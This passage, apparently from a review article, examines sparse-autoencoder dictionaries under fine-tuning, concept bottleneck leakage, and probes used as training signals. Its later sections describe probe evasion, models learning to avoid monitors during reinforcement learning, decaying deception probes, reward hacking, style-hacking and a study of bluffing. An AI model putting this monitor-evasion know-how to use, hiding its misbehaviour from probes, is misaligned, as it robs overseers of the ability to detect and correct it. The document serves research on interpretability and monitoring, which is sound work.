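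The results still weaken the inference from reconstruction to meaning. An SAE with random directions can explain more than half of the variance, so if an old dictionary still reconstructs a fine-tuned model's activations, that is little evidence that it contains the model's concepts, either before or after fine-tuning. A change in which latents are active is also little evidence that meaning was lost. When activations change, a partly random dictionary will also describe them with different latents, and those latents may have had plausible labels. Researchers therefore need to establish that the latents were meaningful before fine-tuning if they want to show that this meaning was lost.

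The refusal experiment needs the same control. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space, combining the 64 directions most similar to the refusal direction from a random set of 65,536 would typically give a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with it. Galichin and colleagues got 0.51 from their trained dictionary, although they ranked latents by activation, not similarity. The match alone therefore doesn't show that the dictionary's latents represent components of refusal. The intervention does show that the combined direction affects refusal, whatever the individual latents mean, but a direction from a partly random dictionary might have worked too, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

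Random directions may also explain part of Prasanth K's results. The directions in the SAEs trained on the effects of fine-tuning had an average similarity of 0.07 to their best matches in the old dictionary. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.067, not about zero as Prasanth K assumes. Training may have found directions unlike the old ones, or it may have left them close to their random starting values, as Korznikov and colleagues observed in one of their own SAEs.

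To test directly whether a label still holds after fine-tuning, researchers would first use it to predict when the latent is active in the base model on new text, including near misses. They would discard labels that fail or that do no better than those from a partly random SAE, then repeat the predictions on the fine-tuned model with the same text. Neither Galichin and colleagues nor Chopra did this, so their results show that latents were active in different places after fine-tuning, but not how many well-founded labels became false.

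## Models trained to act through a frozen dictionary

Researchers can also make a model depend on a frozen dictionary by training it with one layer's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions. The model then has to act through the readout, like a BCI user with a fixed decoder, because information the reconstruction leaves out can't reach the output.

### Adapting a model to its SAE

Inserting an SAE into a model makes its predictions worse. Researchers usually respond by building a better SAE, but Chen and colleagues kept the SAE frozen and adjusted the model. They inserted the SAE after one layer, in most experiments layer 12, and fine-tuned other layers with LoRA. For a layer with weights W₀, the low-rank adapter changes the output from W₀x to

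W₀x + ABx,

where A and B are two narrow tables of trainable weights. If W₀ has 2,304 rows and columns, it holds about 5.3 million weights, while an adapter of rank 64 holds about 295,000.

The adapted model was trained to match the original model's predictions. At every token, the original model, without the SAE, gives probabilities y for the next token, and the adapted model, with the SAE, gives probabilities ŷ. Training adjusted A and B to minimise the KL divergence between y and ŷ, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It used 15 million tokens of general text, far fewer than the trillions used to train a model.

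The researchers measured success by the loss gap, the extra prediction error that the SAE causes. If a model has a loss of 2.50 without the SAE and 2.60 with it, the gap is 0.10, and an adapter that lowers the loss to 2.56 has closed 40% of it. Across Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, the adapters closed between 30% and 55% of the gap. Although predictions improved on average, they got worse on 37% of tokens.

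Using several SAEs at once does far more damage, because each one receives activations that the previous ones have distorted. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83 nats, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,500. Adaptation reduced the loss to 2.78 nats, a typical probability of about 1 in 16. With three SAEs, adaptation reduced the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, lower than the unadapted model's loss with a single SAE.

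### Which layers were allowed to change

None of these figures shows whether the latents kept their meaning. That depends on the rule that determines which of an SAE's latents are active.

The Gemma-2 experiments on the loss gap used JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent is active when its score exceeds its own threshold. With a threshold of 2, for example, a score of 3 stays at 3 and a score of 1 becomes 0. The number of active latents can therefore vary. If the layers before the SAE could change, they might push more scores over their thresholds, and the SAE would then pass on more information just because it had become less sparse. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE.

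This restriction also keeps every latent's value the same for a given text, because the early layers and the encoder do not change. A label that describes which text activates a latent is therefore as accurate after adaptation as it was at calibration.

Training the adapters can make a label wrong if it describes what a latent does to the output. Suppose the reconstruction loses a signal that later layers used to choose between British and American spelling, but keeps a latent for British place names. The adapters could learn to choose the spelling from that latent. It would still be active on the same place names, but increasing its activation would also change how the model spells "colour". Chen and colleagues found that an adapter on just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapters on all later layers. Much of the learning may therefore be a fairly simple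 correction made where the model first receives the reconstruction.

A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active whatever the earlier layers do, so the researchers could adapt every layer, as they did with the seven SAEs in Llama. Adapting the earlier layers can change the activations that the SAE reads, and the training objective doesn't require a latent to respond to the same text as before, because it only compares final predictions.

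In a BCI, the brain that feeds the decoder learns, which is how the output of a shuffled decoder came to show a monkey's goal. Adapting all layers around a TopK SAE allows the same kind of change, because the layers before the SAE can also learn. Adapting only the later layers is more like leaving the brain and the decoder alone and retraining the machine that receives the decoder's commands.

### What the tests could detect

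Chen and colleagues ran a set of standard SAE tests on the riskier arrangement, a TopK SAE in Gemma-2-2B with adapters on every layer.

| Test | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a classifier's bias by switching off latents (best score) | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Disabling the probe for one class without harming the others (best score) | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.732 | 0.760 |
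| Predicting a latent's activity from an automatic label | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| Specific latents taking over from general ones (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The dictionary was at least as useful after adaptation, but these tests cannot show whether its old labels still applied. The first three select the latents that best fit each concept for each model tested. The fourth has a language model write a label from text that activates a latent, then checks the label on other text. If the latents for legal language and cookery had swapped meanings during adaptation, the tests would have found each concept in its new latent, and the scores could have stayed the same.

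A steering experiment did follow four particular latents, for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. The researchers strengthened each latent's direction in the original and adapted models and measured how much more likely this made text on the matching topic. The effect was larger in the adapted model for all four, by 0.4 to 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, with almost no extra effect on unrelated text. This is good evidence that those four directions kept their influence on the output. The experiment did not test whether the latents were still active on the same text, and latents with such distinctive topics may be the least likely to change.

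Some indirect evidence also points against a large change. With the SAE in place, the model's later activations were slightly closer on average to the original model's after adaptation than before. The adapters are also small and start from a model that already works. But average similarity is a weak test of a dictionary, since in Chopra's fine-tuned models the latent values changed much more than the activations did. Chen and colleagues don't report checking the old labels on the same text before and after adaptation, although this would have taken little effort.

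### Learning preferences by steering latents

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used a frozen dictionary for a different purpose. They wanted to see what a model learns when developers train it on human preferences, so they forced everything it learned to pass through labelled latents. Their method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), freezes both the model and the SAE. It trains only an adapter, which reads the activation x at layer 12 and decides how much to raise or lower each latent:

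a = W_a x + b_a

v_i = sign(a_i) · max(|a_i| − τ_i, 0).

The threshold τ_i keeps small adjustments at zero. With a threshold of 0.1, an a_i of 0.4 raises the latent by 0.3, −0.4 lowers it by 0.3, and 0.05 leaves it alone. If f is the list of latent values before steering, the model continues with

f′ = max(f + v, 0)

x′ = x + Decoder(f′) − Decoder(f).

The second line starts from the full activation x, so it keeps the reconstruction error. Only what the adapter learns has to pass through the dictionary, and the rest of the model's information bypasses it. The adapter also takes x as input rather than the latents, so the labels can describe what it changes but not why. The reasons are in the table W_a, which has about 150 million unlabelled weights for the smaller model.

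The researchers trained adapters for the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. Despite the method's name, no reward arrives during trial and error. The training objective, SimPO, directly compares the two responses. If ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the average log-probabilities per token that the model gives the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

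−log σ(β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) − γ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With the values used here, β = 10 and γ = 5, two equally probable responses give a loss of 5.0, and a lead of 0.5 for the preferred response reduces it to 0.7. The adapters reduced the average loss from 6.99 to 2.58 in the smaller model and from 6.09 to 2.46 in the larger one. Training all of the weights instead gave 2.19 and 2.74.

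### Which latents the adapter used

To find out what the adapters had learned, Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort the latents by their published labels. It marked some as alignment latents, such as those for honesty, ethics and refusal, and others as style latents, for punctuation, lists and other formatting. Steering reduced the alignment latents' share of all active latents by 44% in the smaller model and 54% in the larger one, and increased the style latents' share by 155% and 256%, respectively.

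The researchers then cancelled the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the loss again.

| Steering cancelled for | 2B model: latents | 2B model: loss | 9B model: latents | 9B model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Alignment latents | 11,143 | 2.63 | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style latents | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1,889 | 3.21 |
| Both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 4,807 | 4.10 |

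Cancelling style latents increased the loss about 37 times as much per latent as cancelling alignment latents in the smaller model, and about 5.5 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards good presentation as a stand-in for quality, which they call style-hacking.

The adapters relied on the latents in the style category. The researchers also describe precise control over style as causally necessary for the objective, but their follow-up contradicts this for the larger model, where other latents could produce nearly the same improvement. When they trained new adapters that could not change style latents, the larger model's loss still fell to 2.62, about 96% of the original improvement. The smaller model's loss fell only to 3.90, about 70% of its original improvement.

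### Whether the labels matched the use

The conclusion about style also depends on the labels being right. They came from a public database without quality scores, because computing the scores would have cost too much. One of the researchers checked the language model's sorting by hand, on 300 labels per category for each model, and agreed with only about half of its alignment-related classifications. If all the wrongly sorted latents were treated as irrelevant, style latents would have a smaller advantage, but would still matter more than 21 times as much in the smaller model and more than 3 times as much in the larger one. This check tested only whether the categories matched the labels, not whether the labels matched what the latents did.

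The outputs give reason to doubt that the labels describe how the adapter used the latents. In the three published examples, the smaller model answered questions about actors who started on Broadway, the names of US states, and the music of the 1920s. Each time, the same five latents topped the list of those the adapter raised, and the top three had labels about legal terms, the beginnings of documents, and mathematical notation. The answers contained no legal language or equations. They ran words together without spaces, scattered bold-type markers and underscores through the text, and sometimes switched to another alphabet.

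The label "legal terms" may still have been correct for the latent's unsteered value, f. The layers before the latent and the SAE's encoder did not change, so f responded to any given text as before. The adapter changed f′, the value passed to the rest of the model. In the Broadway example, it raised this latent by a reported 0.37 in text that had nothing to do with the law. Readings of f would have kept their calibrated meaning, but a monitor that read f′ would have reported legal terminology in an answer about actors.

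The latent's direction may affect the output in ways that its label, written from the text that activates it, does not cover. If so, the result need not mean that people prefer answers that sound like contracts. Ferrao and colleagues found signs that style latents in the smaller model have several functions. These latents accounted for about half of all latent activity on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and general knowledge, compared with 15 to 20% in the larger model. The study also lacks a control that steers random directions. Partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on several tests, so an adapter steering random directions might reduce the loss just as much, in which case the labels would explain very little.

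The adapters damaged the models in other ways. In a comparison judged by another language model, the larger model's win rate fell from 35% to 0.2%, and its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 76% to zero. This is possible because the objective depends only on the probabilities the model gives to two responses written by someone else, not on responses it writes itself. Training all of the larger model's weights on the same objective did not lower its mathematics score, so forcing the learning through one layer's dictionary probably contributed. Forbidding style latents reduced the damage, leaving a win rate of 5.6% and a mathematics score of 19%.

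### Predicting through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models provide more direct evidence of what happens to named quantities when a network learns to act through them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks of the form

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The first part, g, turns an input such as a knee X-ray into scores for concepts such as "bone spurs". The second part, f, predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor can read the scores, correct any that are wrong, and see how the prediction changes. Because g is trained too, the readout isn't frozen, and only the list of concept names stays fixed.

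Developers can train the two parts one after the other or together. In sequential training, g learns the concepts first and then stays as it is while f learns to use its scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising

λ · (error in the concepts) + (error in the prediction).

Adapting only the layers after a JumpReLU SAE resembles sequential training, because everything that computes the named quantities is already fixed. Adapting all layers around a TopK SAE resembles joint training with λ set to 0, although it starts from a working model and changes that model only through small adapters.

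The scores are usually graded, so they can carry information that their names don't mention. Suppose a clinic refers a patient if an X-ray shows bone spurs, a narrowed joint, or both, but the model's only named concept is "bone spurs". A score above 0.5 counts as "present".

| Bone spurs | Narrowed joint | Refer? | Spur score without leakage | Spur score with leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
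| No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both versions of the score always identify bone spurs correctly. Without leakage, the first two rows get the same score, so if the four kinds of patient are equally common, at most three in four referral decisions can be correct. With leakage, the rule "refer if the score is above 0.25" is always correct. The score is still labelled "bone spurs", but the difference between 0.1 and 0.4 carries information about the narrowed joint.

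Correcting the score to match what its name suggests can make the prediction worse. A doctor sees 0.4 for the second patient, confirms that there are no spurs, and lowers the score to 0.1. The model then predicts that the patient doesn't need a referral, when in fact the patient does.

### The discovery of leakage

Two papers from 2021 showed that this happens in practice. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from X-rays through a single concept at a time. If the bottleneck worked, such a model should do no better than a prediction made from the concept's true value. The jointly trained models did much better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50 depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for predictions from the true values. The errors of sequentially trained models were much closer to those of the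 true-value predictions, which suggested that separate training might solve the problem.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a frozen network's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using images that included no 4s or 5s. They then froze it and trained a second network to decide from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Because both concepts were always absent, their true values were useless for this task and accuracy should have been 50%, but the second network reached 69%.

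A graded score reflects how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a higher "is 4" score even when the network correctly classifies both as "not 4". The second network can use such differences. The same could be true of a JumpReLU SAE with adapters on the later layers. Its latents respond to text exactly as before, but their activation strengths may always have carried information that their labels don't describe, and the adapters can learn to use it.

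Leaving a relevant concept off the list made the leakage worse. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that depended on three concepts but named only two for the model. A model using the true values of those two could reach an AUC of 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Adding an unnamed unit to hold the missing concept did not reliably help, because the named units still encoded part of it. Training the concept representations to be uncorrelated also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

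### Measuring what leaks

Accuracy can't reveal leakage, as the referral example shows. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts a basketball team's name into a concept called "young" because this helps it classify someone as male.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, defined a measure for the information about the task that leaks into a concept:

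leakage = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the correct answer y, I is how much of that uncertainty a quantity removes, ĉ is the model's score, and c is the concept's true value. In the referral example, the uncertainty is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there are spurs removes 0.31 bits, or 38%, while the leaking score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62. A second measure does the same for the information that one concept's score carries about another concept.

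They also compared pairs of models that looked equally good. In one pair, trained on images of simple 3D shapes, both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When every concept score was replaced with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other ended up 67 percentage points below the accuracy that the true concepts would have allowed. Across eight datasets, such corrections tended to do more harm to models with more task leakage, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

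Putting more weight on the concepts during training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Leakage also tended to increase when the final stage was too simple for the task, because some of the computation then moved into the concept scores.

Estimates of leakage still call for some caution. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that, in artificial data, the amount of leakage depended heavily on the number of features and concepts, and the stability of the estimates depended on the classifier used.

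### Remedies and their price

The obvious remedy is to round every score to "present" or "absent" before the final stage. In the referral example, this turns 0.4 into 0 and removes the leak. Rounding may work less well with a long list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

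Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to keep the extra information out of the scores entirely. Their training adds a penalty that pulls a concept's internal score towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. Two patients without spurs should then get the same score for spurs, whatever the state of their joints. To test this, the researchers left some relevant factors off the list of concepts and measured how much the scores revealed about those factors beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table gives results for the strongest penalty.

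| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, with penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Task accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

The first two rows show how much of a bottleneck model's accuracy can come from leakage. The ordinary model predicted the concepts perfectly and the task almost perfectly, but most of its task accuracy came from information outside the listed concepts. Without leakage, task accuracy collapsed. These are extreme cases, because the researchers deliberately chose concepts that predicted the task poorly. On photographs the penalty barely reduced the leakage, so a remedy that works on artificial images may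 do little for realistic ones.

Some designers accept leakage for better accuracy. Concept embedding models replace each score with a list of numbers, which leaves far more room for unnamed information. On MPI3D and CIFAR-10, they carried more of it than an ordinary network with no concepts. Correcting their concepts can still improve their predictions, so Parisini and colleagues warn that good results after corrections don't rule out leakage in these models. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes another design, in which the final stage receives the concepts together with an unrestricted summary of the input, and treats this second path as a direct route for leakage. The reconstruction error in FSRL also bypasses the named quantities, but it only preserves what the frozen model already had.

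Language models have brought the same structure into wider use. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system is a concept bottleneck model if a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. A developer might use one to decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. The language model returns a probability for each answer. If the rule uses these probabilities and the developer trains the model only on whether the final decision was right, the answer to "Does this action delete files?" could come to carry information about something other than file deletion. Replacing the model's answers with verified ones and checking whether the decisions get worse would expose some of this leakage, even when every answer falls on the correct side of 0.5.

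## Probes used as training signals

Placing a frozen dictionary inside a model restricts what the later layers receive without favouring any particular reading. Developers can also train a model towards a particular reading, for example by penalising a high score on a toxicity probe. This risks probe evasion, in which the score falls but the toxicity remains. The risk depends partly on how the score enters the training calculation.

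### Direct and indirect pressure

Suppose the three-unit readout y = x1 + x2 − x3 detects toxicity, and developers add λy to the quantity that training minimises, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training software works out how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect that quantity. For a weight θ, the penalty contributes

λ(∂x1/∂θ + ∂x2/∂θ − ∂x3/∂θ).

The probe's weights, 1, 1 and −1, give the signs in this formula. The calculation therefore finds the change to each of the model's weights that lowers the reading, whether or not that change makes the text less toxic. Researchers call this passing gradients through the probe, and it directly pushes the activations toward values that produce a lower reading.

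Reinforcement learning can use a probe without this calculation. The model writes a response, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to write responses that earn more than average. If the probe's score reduces the reward, a typical update to θ is proportional to

(R − λy − b) · ∂(log p)/∂θ,

where R is the reward for the task, b is the average total reward, and p is the probability that the model gave to the response. The reading is now just a number that makes the update larger, smaller or negative. The probe's weights don't appear, so nothing in the formula points towards activations that would lower the reading.

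Suppose the model writes two responses to the same prompt. Both score 6 on the task, but the probe reads 5 on the first and 1 on the second. If λ is 1, the totals are 1 and 5, with an average of 3. The bracket is therefore −2 for the first response and +2 for the second, so training makes the first less likely. The update would be the same if a human judge had given the same scores as the probe.

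This pressure is indirect, but it can still affect the activations. Every update changes them as a side effect, and if a change happens to lower the probe's readings on some responses, those responses then receive more reward. Developers can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which processes each response after the trained model has written it. The copy's activations depend only on the text, so a change inside the trained model can affect the reward only by changing what the model writes.

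| Use of the probe | What determines its reading | Do gradients pass through the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the training loss | The trained model's activations | Yes |
| Reward, with the probe on the trained model | The trained model's activations | No |
| Reward, with the probe on a frozen copy | The text alone | No |
| Choosing training examples in advance | The original model's activations | No |

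A monkey using a fixed decoder and a language model trained with reinforcement learning both learn by trial and error, without gradients through the readout. The monkey varies the neural activity that the decoder reads, whereas the model varies its words, so the monkey is much more likely to find activity that produces the desired readout.

A model can learn to avoid a monitor even under indirect pressure. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this with a probe that affected training only by reducing the reward. A probe can also fail when it plays no part in training. In earlier experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe fitted to the task reached 1.00.

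### Toxicity probes in a small model

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz applied both direct and indirect pressure to Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. They had it reply to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset, and a separate text classifier labelled each reply as toxic or non-toxic. They then averaged the model's layer 20 activations over each reply and fitted linear probes to predict the label, using 500 replies per probe. Ten probes fitted to different samples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, although all were trained to predict the same label.

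For the indirect version, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments, and a probe picked the least and the most toxic of the five. Wehner and Fritz then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another by minimising

−log σ(0.1 · (r₊ − r₋)),

where σ is the same squeezing function as in SimPO. The quantity r₊ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred reply since training began, and r₋ is the same for the rejected reply. At the start both are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If r₊ rises to 5 and r₋ falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.31. The probe had finished its work before any of this began. In a comparison run, the text classifier picked the pairs and no probe was involved.

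For the direct version, the researchers trained the model to predict 10,000 toxic comments while minimising

prediction error + λp,

where p is the probability of toxicity according to the frozen probe, and λ was 1. Gradients passed through the probe.

After each run, they measured the AUC of the probes used in training, two held-out probes, and two new probes fitted to the trained model's activations.

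| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs from 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs from 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Predicting comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Predicting comments, penalty from 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
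| Predicting comments, penalty from 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22 to 23% of the replies were toxic. DPO reduced this share in every run, and the probes lost the most accuracy in the run that didn't use them. When the text classifier chose the pairs, held-out probes fell to 0.866 and retrained probes to 0.770, compared with 0.938 and 0.926 when one probe chose them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on a probe's choices encourages the model to keep the distinction that the probe detects. They may be right, because replies that the probe ranks far apart already differ in the model's activations, and the model could learn its new preference from that difference. But with either set of pairs, DPO works the same way and reads no activations.

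The results may also have more mundane explanations. The text classifier that picked the pairs also supplied the labels for the final test. If the model learned to write toxic replies that the classifier labeled harmless, a probe that called them toxic would be marked wrong. Training with the classifier also left the fewest toxic replies. A probe fitted to 500 replies from that model would see about 55 toxic examples, compared with about 115 before training, and this alone could make the retrained probes worse.

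Chance could explain much of the rest. Wehner and Fritz ran each version with a single random seed and describe the results as noisy. They don't give the number of replies behind each AUC, but if it was 100, as it was for the toxicity rates, and 11 were toxic, the standard error of the 0.866 figure would be about 0.07, roughly the whole difference from 0.938. The experiment shows that probes can get worse even when training doesn't involve them, but it is weak evidence that choosing pairs with a probe reduces the decline.

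With direct pressure, 35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without it. Every comment in the training set was toxic, so a correct probe should have given high readings, but the training pushed those readings down while teaching the model to predict the same toxic text. The single training probe had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without a penalty, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. The penalty was weak, so these AUCs offer limited reassurance. In a preliminary test with ten probes, multiplying λ by 1,000 only reduced toxicity from 37% to 34%. The paper doesn't give the AUCs from those stronger runs, which would have tested the probes harder.

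### What a high AUC leaves out

Wehner and Fritz think the probes kept their AUCs because the penalty lowered all the scores but left them in much the same order. AUC depends only on order, since it is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Suppose two toxic replies score 6 and 5 before training, two harmless replies score 2 and 1, and a monitor raises an alarm above 4. After training, the toxic replies score 3 and 2 and the harmless ones −1 and −2. The AUC is 1.0 both times, but the monitor now misses both toxic replies. Lowering its threshold to 1 would fix this.

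The same thing can happen after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when such training teaches a model to bluff, used a frozen probe to detect whether the answer to a problem could be derived, with a positive score meaning that it could. After training, the average score in each of ten runs was between 22 and 27 for problems with derivable answers and between 2 and 13 for the others. The probe still ranked the problems well, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. But the typical problem without a derivable answer now had a positive score, so the original cutoff of zero misclassified it.

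A probe in this state has kept part of its meaning. Higher scores still go with the same property, but a given score no longer means what it did at calibration. People who only rank cases for review may not notice the change, but a monitor that blocks everything above a fixed score could stop blocking anything.

### Rewards from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes on a frozen copy of a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, to train the model to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. Checking each claim with a web search is slow and expensive, so they ran the searches once to label claims and fitted the probes to predict those labels.

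The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which searched the web to check claims in the model's long answers to factual questions. The training then worked in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When the probes flag a claim, the model decides in a separate exchange whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes out the change.
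3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections, both from the frozen copy's activations.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring changes more likely.

The researchers multiplied each probe score by two other scores, for legibility and relevance, which the frozen copy stated in words. A change that raised the probe score but was unreadable would therefore receive little reward.

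Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of this came from running the probes alongside the trained model. Corrections placed in the answer accounted for 35 percentage points by making the rest of the answer more accurate. Repairing the flagged claims accounted for another 13, with the probes choosing the best of 32 candidate changes each time. The remaining 10 points came from the model making fewer false claims unaided. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so the drop wasn't just a result of claiming less. The original model, with the same monitoring and corrections but no reinforcement learning, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%.

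Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model, whose activations they had not used for the rewards. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 candidate changes, once from the frozen copy's activations and once from the trained model's. The proportion of claims successfully corrected or retracted was essentially the same either way. This test used one seed and checked only whether the probes still ranked candidates well.

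The probes that find false claims also worked on the trained model. When the corrections were inserted into the answer, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all the false claims. The second probe's AUC had been 0.94 on the original model, but that test used claims Gemini had already marked, so the figures don't show how much training reduced the probes' accuracy.

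Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Features as Rewards*, claims that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The experiment can't show this because the rewards came from a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations would not in itself have raised its reward. Prasad and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they accept that more optimisation might defeat their safeguard.

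All seven researchers worked at Goodfire, which has a financial interest in the result. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises the savings alongside Silico, the company's platform for building models, which costs $1,000 a month according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The same Gemini procedure supplied the training labels and the final scores, so an error that Gemini makes consistently could be counted as correct in both training and evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand, but an outside replication with a different judge would be more convincing.

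A probe on a frozen copy closely resembles an ordinary reward model, the separate network that developers train to predict which responses people prefer. Many reward models are language models with a linear layer on top, which is much the same as a probe on the last layer. Both carry the familiar risk that the trained model learns to produce text that scores well without being good, but using a frozen copy removes any reward for making the trained model's own activations harder to read.

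### Updating the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a stronger test of direct pressure, in which probes were the only signal for better behaviour. With a single probe, its penalty for each token is

max(0, 1 + z),

where z is the probe's score and a positive score indicates harmful or dishonest text. A token with a score of 2 costs 3, one with a score of 0 costs 1, and one with a score of −1 or lower costs nothing. Another term discouraged the model from changing how it answered ordinary requests.

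The researchers used a probe to penalise two models that had readily complied with harmful requests. When the probe stayed frozen, the penalty fell to zero, but the models' answers to such requests still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially in other runs, where the researchers updated the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples each time. They used the same approach to make a third model, Qwen3-14B, more honest. Its score on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes.

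Updating the probe is a form of co-adaptation. In a BCI, the user and the engineer who refits the decoder both want the readout to work. But here, training pushes the model to lower the probe's reading, while each update restores the probe's ability to tell the labelled examples apart.

The researchers then fitted new linear probes to the trained models.

| | Harmfulness, Mistral 7B | Harmfulness, Llama 3 8B | Dishonesty, Qwen3-14B |
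|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| After training with one linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After training with 16 non-linear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

So the models still distinguished harmful from harmless text about as clearly as before. But these AUCs come from labelled text like that used to fit the original probes, so they don't by themselves show that a probe would catch the model's own misbehaviour.

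The better behaviour was also not always what a developer would want. The models in the harmfulness experiments explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they often treated the request as harmless or produced disrupted text. This can happen because a probe's score shows which activations to avoid but not what a good answer looks like. The honesty experiments didn't have this problem, and the answers stayed coherent.

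### The dispute over training on internals

Many people who work on AI safety think that developers shouldn't use probes as training signals at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the basic objection in a 2022 essay, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) identifies as *AGI Ruin*. He wrote, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Penalising the unwanted thoughts that a detector finds favours a model with fewer such thoughts, but it also favours one whose unwanted thoughts are harder to detect.

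Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, turned this into a rule in 2025 and called breaking it "the most forbidden technique". The rule allows developers to train on a model's output, but never on how the model produced it or on the output of tools that reveal that process. Developers need those tools to discover misbehaviour, and training on their output would keep developers from seeing what the model is doing where it matters most. Goodfire's plans revived discussion of the rule in February 2026, when *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) discussed whether the company was managing the risk properly.

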